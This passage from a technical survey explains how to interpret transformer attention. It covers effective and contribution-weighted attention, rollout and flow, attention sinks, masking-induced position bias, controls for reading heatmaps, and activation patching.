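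These weights leave the output exactly as it was, unlike the alternatives Jain and Wallace found by searching, which changed the prediction slightly. But a similar objection applies, because a head computes its weights from queries and keys of limited length and so can't produce arbitrary ones. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) criticises Brunner and colleagues for largely ignoring this limit and proposes modified encoders whose weights are closer to unique. But it also points out that in longer texts, a token's vector is more likely to be a combination of other tokens' vectors, which makes the weights less unique.

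Brunner and colleagues suggested removing the part of the weights that cancels out and so doesn't affect the output. They called what remains effective attention. For the values 1, 2 and 3, both sets of weights reduce to about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. These still give 2, but they no longer sum to 1, and in other cases some can be negative. In BERT, Brunner and colleagues found that effective attention resembled the original weights less and less as texts grew beyond 64 tokens. In the middle layers, the large weights on the marker that separates two passages disappeared, so they had made no difference to the output.

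Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that a faithful explanation should support the claim "if the weights had been different, the prediction would have been different", which non-unique weights do not. Their solution, efficient attention, also removes the part that cancels out but keeps the weights summing to 1. In the example, both sets of weights become one third each. They tested it on classifiers like those in the 2019 dispute, with one attention layer and no transformer. Replacing the original weights with efficient attention left the predictions almost unchanged, with typical differences of 0.02 to 0.03, while clearly different efficient weights gave different predictions.

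Efficient attention can contain negative weights, which make it harder to read than ordinary attention. With the same three values, weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 become about 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09, which contradicts Naim and Asher's claimed proof that negative weights never occur. A heatmap of efficient attention can also be uninformative, even though the weights are unique. Naim and Asher observe that removing the redundant part tends to leave the weights close to uniform, which gives a reader little help in deciding which words mattered.

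Non-uniqueness is a limited problem for explaining an output, because the software records the weights the head actually used. The proof does rule out the stronger claim that only those weights could have produced the head's output. The same caution applies to contributions. With values of 1, 2 and 3, the first set of weights gives contributions of 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6, and the second gives 0.4, 0.4 and 1.2. Both sets sum to 2. Contributions describe how the head arrived at its sum in this run, but other contributions may have given the same sum.

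### Counting the size of the vector

The simplest correction multiplies each attention weight by the length of the projected value vector, its norm:

$$\| a_{ij}\, \tilde v_j \| = a_{ij}\, \| \tilde v_j \|$$

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) applied this correction to BERT, using 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. The correction matters only when the projected vectors differ in length. In most heads the lengths varied moderately, with a standard deviation that averaged 22% of the mean. In one head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so of two tokens with equal weights, one could add a vector about thirteen times as long as the other's.

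BERT's heads often give very large weights to punctuation and the separator marker, but earlier work had found that changing the weights on the separator made no difference to BERT's predictions of hidden words. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the heads mostly paired these large weights with short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. The heads apparently put weight on the separator when they have nothing useful to copy, and a heatmap shows this as strong attention.

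In BERT, a word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector but only 0.06 with its attention weight. The model reduces the contribution of common words like "the" by giving them short vectors, an effect that a heatmap of attention weights would not show.

Kobayashi and colleagues also returned to translation, where they could check the measure against human word alignments. They trained a transformer to translate German into English and aligned each English word with the German word that had the largest weighted vector. These alignments were more accurate than those based on the largest attention weight. This is better evidence than the BERT results that the correction picks out the right words, because the human alignments don't come from the model.

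Ranking tokens by norm assumes that longer vectors have more influence, which can be wrong in two ways. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel each other, yet both would rank as important. A vector can also be long because of components that don't affect the answer. In the opening example, the norm would correctly rank "Poland" as the largest contributor but would not show that it pushed against "London".

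### Counting direction

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add direction. Their measure is the share of the output that each token accounts for, along the direction in which the output points:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot (a_{ij}\, \tilde v_j)}{\| o_i \|^2} = a_{ij} \cdot \frac{\| \tilde v_j \|}{\| o_i \|} \cdot \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

The cosine is 1 when the token's vector points the same way as the output, 0 when it is at right angles to the output and −1 when it points the opposite way. The shares sum to 1, like attention weights, but a token with a negative cosine has a negative share. For most of their experiments, Cunningham and Muça Cirone take $o_i$ to be the combined output of all the heads in a layer, so a head also gets little credit if the other heads cancel its output.

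Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measure on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. In each layer they ranked the tokens by their average contribution to later positions, set the projected value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting the text. This applies the tests of comprehensiveness and sufficiency inside the model. On a set of mathematics problems, contribution weights did best on both tests for every model, followed by norm-weighted attention and then raw attention weights. Results on educational web text were similar. When they ranked tokens across all layers at once, the advantage of contribution weights shrank but held in most cases. They present these comparisons as curves, without a table of the gains.

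Cunningham and Muça Cirone's set-up favours their measure by exempting attention sinks from removal. Sinks are tokens that receive a large weight almost regardless of content. When they allowed sinks to be removed, zeroing the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse at once. They take this as a sign that attention overrates sinks, but their test counts greater damage as evidence of a more faithful ranking, so the collapse could equally count in favour of attention. It is safest to apply their result only to the other tokens, which are usually the ones an explanation is about.

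To find out which factor matters most, they fitted simple models that predicted the contribution weights from only some of the three factors. The table gives the share of variance that each combination explained for Llama 3.1 8B on web text.

| Factors used | First token | All later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Attention weight × vector length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Attention weight × direction | 0.611 | 0.834 |
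| Vector length × direction | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For tokens after the first, the attention weight alone explains a little under half of the variation in contributions. Adding direction helps much more than adding length, so the norm correction leaves out the more important of the two missing factors. (Since contribution weights are by definition the product of all three factors, the table shows which ones vary in ways that matter. It isn't separate evidence that the product is faithful.)

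The first token's attention weight is a very poor measure of its contribution to the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the token received 0.708 of the attention on average but accounted for 0.142 of the output. The paper prints the same figures for the 3B model, which looks like a copying error, so the size of the gap is uncertain. For the 1B model, the figures are 0.632 and 0.243.

Contribution weights become hard to read when a head's contributions nearly cancel. If the vectors in the opening example contained only the push towards "London", the output would be −0.03, and the shares would be about −2.3 for the full stop, −6.7 for "London" and 10 for "Poland". These shares sum to 1, but they are unsuitable for colouring a heatmap.

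The example also shows that a positive share means a token pushes the same way as the layer's output, whether or not that output favors the answer. "Poland" gets a positive share because it pushes the same way as the head as a whole, which is away from "London". Explaining the choice of "London" requires the dot product with the vector for "London", as in the opening table.

### When a position no longer stands for one word

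All the measures so far assign contributions to positions, so they share the heatmap's problem that the word labels become less accurate with depth.

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, encountered this problem while studying how language models represent abstraction, such as whether a head links "Labradoodle" to "dog". They followed the usual procedure of extracting attention maps from every layer and head and looking for meaningful links, then tested its assumptions. By the middle layers, the vector at a position was much less similar to the token's initial vector and combined information from several positions. The maps still looked linguistically structured after the researchers shuffled the token vectors, swapped positions or added noise to the attention scores.

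That second finding is the more troubling one for anybody who reads heatmaps. If a map of scrambled input looks as sensible as a map of the real text, then looking sensible is no evidence that the model used the relation it seems to show. But the paper describes both findings in words, without figures, so it is impossible to judge how much similarity the vectors lost or how often the scrambled maps would have fooled a reader. (It does give figures for its other experiments, which are about predicting word properties.)

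Brunner and colleagues found evidence on the other side when they measured how much information about each input word remains in BERT's later vectors. They ran 408 examples, with 21,723 tokens in total, through the model and tried to identify the original word at each position from its vector, choosing among the words in that example. Picking the word with the most similar starting vector worked up to about the fourth layer and then got steadily worse. But when they first trained a linear map to translate later vectors back into starting vectors, they identified 93% of tokens correctly even in the last layer.

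A model can keep information about a word in a different form, so the falling similarity that Abdelhalim and colleagues describe does not by itself show that the information is lost.

A word can be identifiable from its vector even when most of the vector comes from other tokens. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how strongly each vector depended on each input token. The token's own share had a median of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. It was usually still the largest share, but in the last two layers another token had a larger one at 30% of positions. So when a late head attends to "Poland", the word is probably still recognisable at that position, but most of the content there comes from the words around it.

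These figures may not carry over to models that generate text. BERT was trained to fill in hidden words, which favours preserving information about the word at each position. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) summarises research by Voita and colleagues in which models trained this way partly lost the identity of tokens in early layers and rebuilt it towards the end. Models trained to predict the next word instead lost information about the past from layer to layer. In these models, the final vector at "Poland" is mainly used to predict what follows "Poland", so labelling it with the input word is probably more misleading than in BERT.

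### Following attention through the layers

If the representation at each position mixes information from several tokens, one remedy is to trace the mixing back to the input. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to do this using only attention weights. One of them, attention rollout, treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. It multiplies the proportions along each route through the layers, then adds the products for all routes that lead to the same input token.

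Abnar and Zuidema also allow for the content that a position keeps in the residual stream from one layer to the next. They average the weights over all heads in the layer and then give half of the total to the position itself. If $W_\ell$ is the table of averaged weights in layer $\ell$ and $I$ is the identity matrix, which links each position only to itself, then rollout over $L$ layers is the matrix product

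$$R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1, \qquad A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} W_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

For example, a two-layer model might have an input of three tokens: "London", a full stop and a question mark, in that order. In the first layer, the full stop gives 0.8 of its attention to "London" and 0.2 to itself, and the question mark gives 0.2 to "London", 0.2 to the full stop and 0.6 to itself. In the second layer, the question mark gives 0.1 to "London", 0.7 to the full stop and 0.2 to itself. After the halving, the route from the question mark through the full stop to "London" contributes 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14. The direct route adds 0.05, and the route that stays at the question mark in the second layer and goes to "London" in the first adds 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the rollout score for "London" is 0.25.

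The other method, attention flow, treats the weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. A route can carry only as much as its smallest capacity, and an algorithm finds the maximum flow from the final position to each input token without exceeding any capacity. The route through the full stop now carries 0.35, the smaller of 0.35 and 0.4, and the total for "London" is 0.50.

| Input token | Attention weight in second layer | Rollout | Flow |
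|---|---|---|---|
| "London" | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Full stop | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Question mark | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Rollout and flow both reassign some of the credit that the raw map gave to the full stop. Flow gives "London" a higher score than the full stop, while rollout gives it a slightly lower one, and the weights alone are not enough to determine which is right. The flow scores don't sum to 1 because the algorithm computes each of them separately.

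Abnar and Zuidema tried both methods on a six-layer transformer that had to decide whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word, measured the change in the probability of the correct answer, and compared the resulting ranking with the attention scores. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The first layer's raw weights reached 0.69 without combining layers, so rollout and flow barely improved on them.

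The results for a pretrained model were much weaker. Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film-review sentences. The last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. A correlation of 0.14 is hardly enough to justify using the scores to explain a prediction, although the gradients could be part of the problem.

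Rollout's assumptions give several reasons to expect weak results. It assumes that a position keeps half its content in every layer, which nothing guarantees, and it averages over heads that do different things. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) point out in *LIG* that rollout ignores the size of the value vectors and everything the feed-forward layers do. Rollout therefore repeats in every layer the mistake of equating attention weight with contribution. Suzuki and colleagues instead use gradients to measure the attention and feed-forward steps within a layer separately, but have analysed only BERT this way. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses rollout, but describes its results as what rollout encodes, not as the exact course of the model's internal vectors.

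In models that generate text, the mask hides later tokens from each position, so only the first tokens are available to almost every position, and they accumulate credit in every layer. Abnar and Zuidema had tested only models without this mask, but they warned that both methods would be biased towards the start of the text unless the mask's effect was corrected for first.

*AtMan* (2023) reports that rollout, when adapted to such models, reached an average precision of 23.1 on a question-answering dataset, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which manipulates the attention weights and measures the effect on the output. Precision here means agreement with reference answers, so the comparison may reflect plausibility more than faithfulness. Flow required too much computation to test. Its computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the text requires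 about 16 times as much.

*AtMan* also notes that rollout does not use the model's output probabilities. For the Polish prompt, rollout would give the input tokens the same scores whether the answer being explained was "London" or "Warsaw".

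## Separating patterns that come from the architecture

Some features of an attention map would appear regardless of the text. In most language models, the first token receives high attention weights in many maps, and information from early tokens can reach the end of a text by more routes than information from late ones. Anyone who uses a map to explain an output has to recognise these features first. Otherwise they will look for a reason in the prompt, and in a long prompt they will probably find something that seems to fit.

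### Why the first token gets so much weight

A head's weights have to sum to 1 even when the text contains nothing the head could use. A head that attends to country names must still distribute all its weight among the tokens of a soup recipe. In trained models, most of that weight usually goes to an attention sink, most often the first token. Many models add a start marker to every text, so the brightest column in an attention heatmap often belongs to a token the user never typed.

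Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while trying to run models on texts of unlimited length. To save memory, they let the model attend only to the most recent tokens, and it broke down as soon as it could no longer attend to the first ones. They measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On a long book, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. When they replaced those first four tokens with line breaks, the perplexity was 5.60 and the model still gave them a lot of weight. The model therefore needed tokens from the start of the text, but their content hardly mattered. The first token is convenient as a sink because every later token can attend to it.

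This can also make ablation of the first token misleading. Removing the token can damage the model's predictions generally, so it may appear to be the most important token in almost any prompt. Replacing it with another token in the same position, as Xiao and colleagues did using line breaks, is a fairer test of whether the word mattered.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed more clearly, in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, that the text has little effect on attention sinks. They fed the models ordinary text, random tokens, and a single repeated token, and counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 0.3 of its weight on average. The table shows the percentage of heads with a sink.

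| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0.0 |

Most of the sinks remain even when the input is random tokens, which have no meaning to attend to. The zeros in the last column occur because Mistral and Llama use position only when a head compares a query with a key, so a run of identical tokens produces the same vector at every position. The first token is then no better a sink than the others, and the weight spreads over all of them. GPT-2 adds a position code to each starting vector, which presumably keeps its first token distinct.

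Gu and colleagues also found that in Llama 3 8B, the first token, which acts as the sink, has much shorter value vectors than other tokens. Its keys are short too, but they get high scores because they point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. Since the value vectors are so short, the head adds little to the residual stream despite the large attention weight. This gap also shows up in contribution weights.

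A training experiment supports this reading. Gu and colleagues trained small models, with about 60 million parameters, in which every head had one extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18% to zero, while 73% of heads had a sink on the extra key. The models predicted text as well as those without the extra key. Weight on a value of zero can't bring in information, so the extra key served only to absorb weight.

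### The circuit in GPT-2

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in the smallest GPT-2 to particular parts of the model. They studied it on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn from film reviews, mathematics problems and code. Tokens in the second half of each text gave 56.3% of their attention weight to the first position, averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11. Heads that spread their weight evenly would have given it about 3%.

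Each head in GPT-2 adds a fixed learned vector, the query bias, to every query. The first layer's feed-forward step turns the code for position 1 into a vector with a few very large entries, and the key matrices of heads in later layers turn those entries into a key that matches the query bias. Every later token therefore gives the first position a high score before its own content is taken into account. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this explanation by changing one part at a time.

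| Change | Weight on first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the first token's word vector to zero | 56.1% |
| Give position 1 the code for position 2 | 1.7% |
| Remove the query biases | 25.1% |
| Skip all feed-forward layers | 28.3% |
| Zero the three key-matrix columns that use the very large entries | 36.7% |
| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 56.3% |

Deleting the word has almost no effect, but changing its position code nearly eliminates the sink. The circuit doesn't carry over to other models, though. Many have sinks despite lacking query biases or position codes of this kind, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different designs must produce sinks in different ways. Someone explaining another model can expect a sink without knowing how it arises.

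### What a sink does for the model

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks protect a model from over-mixing. Every attention layer blends vectors from different positions, and after enough blending they become hard to tell apart. Lee (2025) compares the process in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* to stirring dollops of paint until only one colour is left. A head that puts its weight on a nearly empty value vector adds very little to the blend.

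To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through the layers. The effect spread much further when they removed the start marker, and the attention maps became smoother. Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token more than 0.8 of their weight was 46% for the 8B model, 73% for the 70B model and 78% for the 405B model. (The paper's introduction describes the 78% as a share of attention, but it is a share of heads.) Small models of about 120 million parameters had almost no sinks when trained on texts of 128 tokens, but many when trained on longer texts.

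The bright first column can help identify when a head is idle. One head in Gemma 7B attends sharply to an apostrophe when the previous token is one, and otherwise to the start marker. In the example, its value vector is longest for the apostrophe and shortest for the start marker. So if this head's map shows nearly all the weight on the start marker, the head was probably idle at that position, and an explainer can look elsewhere for the component that produced the answer.

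A start marker also can't carry information about the prompt. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, point out that under the usual mask the first token attends only to itself, so in any given layer its vector is the same for every prompt. A head therefore reads the same information from it each time, although the weight the head gives it can vary with the prompt. When they lifted the mask for this token in one layer, so that it could gather information from the whole prompt, later tokens gave it less weight and gave the prompt's content more.

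If the model uses no start marker, the first token is an ordinary word, and its vector contains information about that word. Gu and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that sinks can also form on full stops and line breaks further into the text. A bright column on the full stop after "London" might therefore be a sink, a source of information about "London", or both. You can tell which only by examining its value vector or running an ablation.

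### Models without sinks

In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proves that a model that uses the softmax can't do one kind of task without sinks. The model gets a start marker followed by tokens with random content, one of which is a trigger. At the trigger, it must output the average of the tokens so far, not counting the start marker. At every other position, it must output zero. The task imitates heads like the one for apostrophes.

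The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, at a position other than the trigger, a head gives noticeable weight to an ordinary token. The output there has to be zero, so the value matrix and output projection must map that token to almost zero. But the head uses the same matrices at the trigger, where its output has to depend on that token. The head can meet both requirements only by putting the weight on the start marker, which has no content to preserve. For a single layer, Ran-Milo shows that as the error approaches zero, the weight on the start marker approaches 1 at all positions other than the trigger. For several layers, a weaker result guarantees a sink in at least one layer at one position.

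The proof covers models that consist only of attention layers and must output almost exactly zero. A real head can tolerate a small stray output, and feed-forward layers could help cancel it, so the theorem doesn't establish that any particular sink in Llama is unavoidable. It does identify the cause, which is the requirement that attention weights sum to 1. Ran-Milo also constructs a head that solves the task perfectly without a sink by using ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't have that requirement.

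Experiments on trained language models support this. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax in a 1-billion-parameter model with a function that scores each token separately, so that the scores again didn't have to add up to a fixed total. The share of heads with an attention sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, and the model predicted text almost as well.

Another solution keeps the softmax and adds a gate. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the vector at the current position. In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and its share in layer 21 fell from 83% to 4%. The average stayed much higher, at 30.1%, when all heads shared the same gate values, and at 45.1% when the gate could close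 only halfway. Heads apparently stop using the first token as a sink once each can switch off its own output.

Attention maps from a gated model look cleaner, but they can mislead in a new way. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its weight to "London" while its gate is at 0.02. The map shows a strong link, but the head adds almost nothing. In an ungated model, the same head would probably have put its weight on the first token and looked idle. The risk is real because most gates in Qiu and colleagues' model were nearly closed, with an average value of 0.116. Measuring a token's contribution in such a model requires multiplying by the gate as well as the attention weight.

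### How the mask favours early tokens

The mask that hides later tokens creates a second pattern, even when no head gives the first token extra weight. In a text of three tokens, if each head spreads its weight evenly over the tokens it can attend to, the first position attends only to itself, the second gives half its weight to each of the first two tokens, and the third gives one third to each of the three. This example leaves out the residual stream for now.

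In the second layer, the last position again takes one third from each position. But the vector at the second position is now half first token, and the vector at the third position is one third first token. The first token's total share is

$$\tfrac13\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13\right) = \tfrac{11}{18}$$

The second token gets 5/18 and the third 2/18, which leaves 11/18 for the first, even though all three had equal weight in every attention map the last position produced. A third layer increases the imbalance.

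| Set-up | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two layers | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Three layers | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Two layers, each position keeping half its content | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved the general version in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. In a stack of masked attention layers without a residual stream, the first token's share approaches 1 as layers are added, regardless of the text. This happens partly because softmax gives every visible token a weight above zero. Limiting how many earlier tokens each token can attend to slows the drift but doesn't stop it. If all tokens can attend to the first few tokens, the final total is split among those few.

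Real models don't end up this way, and the last row of the table suggests why. When every position keeps half its content from one layer to the next, as it does in attention rollout, the last token has the most influence and the middle one has the least. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) analyses the opposing effects involved. The mask shifts influence towards the start of the text, while the residual stream and position encodings that favour nearby tokens shift it towards the end. The result is often a U-shaped profile, which fits the finding that models make poor use of information in the middle of long texts.

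Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated how much attention adds in each layer relative to what the residual stream carries forward, whereas rollout assumes that every layer keeps half. They then compared the predicted profile with each position's actual influence, measured with gradients and by blanking out tokens. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between the two was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory without a residual stream. Rollout's fixed half did about as badly as that theory.

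If attention's share were the same in every layer, the first token would still dominate in a model with enough layers. Herasimchyk and colleagues show that this can be avoided only if attention's share shrinks fast enough across layers for the sum of the shares to stay finite. They don't claim that real models meet this condition. For a model with a finite number of layers, the measured profile is more useful than the limit.

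### Built in or learned?

Training may still play a part in the profile, despite the close fit. Herasimchyk and colleagues took their attention matrices from trained models and averaged them over many texts. Averaging removes most of what depends on a particular text, but it keeps any preference for certain positions that the heads learned. In work they cite, position biases persisted after the words were scrambled, which is a stronger sign that meaning isn't the cause.

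Training shapes the sinks. In Gu and colleagues' small models, sinks appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, although the mask is in place from the first step. When every training text had the same token in second or third place, the sink formed there instead of on the first token. When the first two tokens of every text were random, the sink mostly moved to the second. So the softmax makes a sink useful, but the training data help determine where it forms.

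The vectors can also carry information about position. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) describes an experiment in which a model had to find an entry in a list of 50 pairs. Changing the mask in earlier layers shifted the attention in later ones, so the later heads must have been responding to something the earlier layers had written into the vectors. This makes it hard to tell from one layer whether a bias comes from the mask or from learning.

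An explanation should treat sinks and position bias differently. A sink's weight overstates what the token contributed, so the explanation should discount it. Position bias, however, may actually increase a token's influence on the output. If a long prompt begins with the false sentence about London and the model answers "London", the sentence's position may be part of the explanation, along with its wording.

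### Layers with partial maps or none

In a layer with a sliding window, each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, and the rest of its row in the attention map is blank. A blank cell means that the head could not attend to that token, whereas a near-zero weight in a full map means that it could but gave the token almost no weight. Tokens outside the window can still affect the current one over several layers. With a window of 1,024 tokens including the current one, information can move forward by at most 1,023 positions per layer, so a token 5,000 positions earlier can have an effect after five layers.

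The size of the attention window also affects attention sinks. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the sink stayed on the first token of the text while the window included it. After that, the oldest token in the window typically did not become a sink, and small enough windows prevented sinks altogether. An attention map from late in a long text can therefore look quite different from a map of the same head near the start, for reasons unrelated to the content.

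Sparse attention computes weights for only some of the tokens, and in many designs the choice depends on the text. The weights over the chosen tokens still sum to 1, so they show how the head divided its attention after the selection. To explain why "London" is missing from the attention map, an explainer also needs the scores or rules used to select the tokens.

Linear attention drops the softmax so that the layer doesn't have to compare every pair of tokens. In its simplest form, the sum over earlier tokens can be rearranged:

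$$\sum_{j \le i} (q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j = q_i \Big(\sum_{j \le i} k_j^{\top} v_j\Big)$$

The bracket on the right is a fixed-size table to which the layer adds each new token. The model never computes the separate weights on the left. An analyst can still work them out, but they may be negative and needn't sum to 1. When Gu and colleagues tested designs of this kind for attention sinks, they had to take absolute values and divide by the total to get values comparable to attention weights. A heatmap made this way depends on how the analyst normalized the values as well as on what the model computed.

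State-space layers, such as those in the Mamba family, also carry a running summary of fixed size and update it at each token. If a layer kept half of its summary at every step, a token three steps back would count for one eighth. In practice the amount kept can depend on the text and differ between entries of the summary, so one could calculate a separate table of influences for each entry, but none of these tables is an attention map in the usual sense. Ran-Milo cites work that found no sinks in Mamba-based models, as one would expect if no weights have to sum to 1.

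When a model combines such layers with ordinary attention, the attention maps show only part of how information moves between positions. A token with little weight in every map may still have influenced the answer through the other layers.

### Controls for reading a map

The first check is whether the software added the start marker the model was trained with. In one of Barbero and colleagues' small models, which always had the marker in training, leaving it out removed nearly all sinks and raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. Attention maps made without the marker may look free of sinks, but they come from a model that no longer works properly.

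It's safer to delete the first column without rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1, although many people do rescale them. Suppose one head gives the start marker 0.96 and "London" 0.03, and another gives them 0.10 and 0.60. After rescaling, "London" has 0.75 in the first head and 0.67 in the second, so the idle head seems to attend more to "London" than the active one does. Averaging rescaled maps over all heads would count hundreds of idle heads as much as the active ones.

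Running a head on unrelated text shows what it does by default. For example, one can run it on a hundred other texts of the same length, record the weight that the last token gives to each position, and check whether the weight on "London" is outside the usual range for its position. Random tokens also work, because most sinks still appear with them, but a single repeated token is unsuitable because it makes the sinks in Mistral and Llama disappear, giving a baseline that no real text would have. The comparison texts should keep the start marker and any fixed instructions, because these also affect the attention map.

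Reordering the input separates a word from its place. Suppose the prompt contains the sentence about London and another one that says the meeting is on Tuesday, followed by the question about Poland. Swapping the two sentences might change one head's weights at the question mark like this:

| Order | Weight on "London" | Weight on "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|
| London first | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Tuesday first | 0.12 | 0.25 |

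In these invented figures, coming first adds 0.18 to the weight on either word, while being "London" rather than "Tuesday" adds only 0.05 in either place. Someone who saw only the top row would have read the 0.30 as a strong response to the false capital. Real weights won't separate so neatly, because moving a sentence also changes the tokens before it, which changes the vectors at its positions. The method also needs sentences whose order doesn't affect the meaning, which rules out most stories and many arguments.

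The same swap works for models without usable attention maps if we record the probability of "London" instead of the attention weight. If that probability falls when the sentence moves, the sentence's position influenced the answer, whatever kind of layer carried the information.

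## Finding the components that produced the answer

Deleting words from a prompt shows which ones mattered, but not what the model did with them. If a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", the answer comes from the model, not the prompt. To find which components supplied it, researchers change values inside the model and measure the effect on the answer.

### Swapping one internal value

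Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, give the model the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its internal values, for example the output of every feed-forward layer at every position.
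2. In the altered run, give it the Colosseum prompt and record how strongly it prefers "Rome" to "Paris".
3. In the patched run, give it the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one internal value with the saved one from the clean run.

If the patched run's output moves towards "Paris", the swapped value carried some of the information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Repeating the patch at every layer and position shows where that information is. The two prompts need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

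A common measure is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". If $D$ is this difference, the effect of a patch is

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{altered}}}$$

Suppose $D$ is 5 in the clean run, −3 in the altered run and 1 in the patched run. The patch's effect is then 4/8, so it restored half of the preference for "Paris".

Which components the test can find depends on how the prompt is altered. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give several variations on "The Colosseum is in". Changing the landmark to the Louvre locates the components that deal with the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian locates those that represent its language. A component that prepares the model to name a city behaves the same way for the Colosseum and the Louvre, so swapping its output between those two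 prompts changes nothing, even though the model may need it to answer.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, putting a value from the altered run into the clean run and checking whether the answer breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda show why the two directions can give different results, using an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next feed-forward layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". The altered prompt consists of random words.

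| Component | Does restoring it alone bring back "Prize"? | Does damaging it alone remove "Prize"? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector of "Peace" | No | Yes |
| Head that copies "Nobel" | No | Yes |
| Neuron that detects the combination | Yes | Yes |

Restoring the head's output fails because the other half of the combination is still a random word, while restoring the neuron works because its saved value already reflects both words. So a patch late in the model can restore the whole answer even if most of the computation happened earlier.

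When either of two heads can supply the answer, damaging only one has no effect, but restoring either one after both are damaged recovers the answer. Restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient for the answer, while damaging it tests whether it is necessary. An explanation based on only one of these tests should claim only what that test can show.

### How a model recalls a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known use of activation patching. It examines where GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts. The researchers used 1,000 factual statements, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They made the altered run by adding random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's name, rather than by naming a different landmark. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6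 percentage points on average.

They then restored clean values one place at a time. Values at the end of the prompt in late layers had strong effects, as expected, because the model is about to produce the answer there. Surprisingly, so did values at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. Restoring the residual stream at that token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average. Restoring feed-forward outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention outputs mattered more than feed-forward outputs at the end of the prompt.

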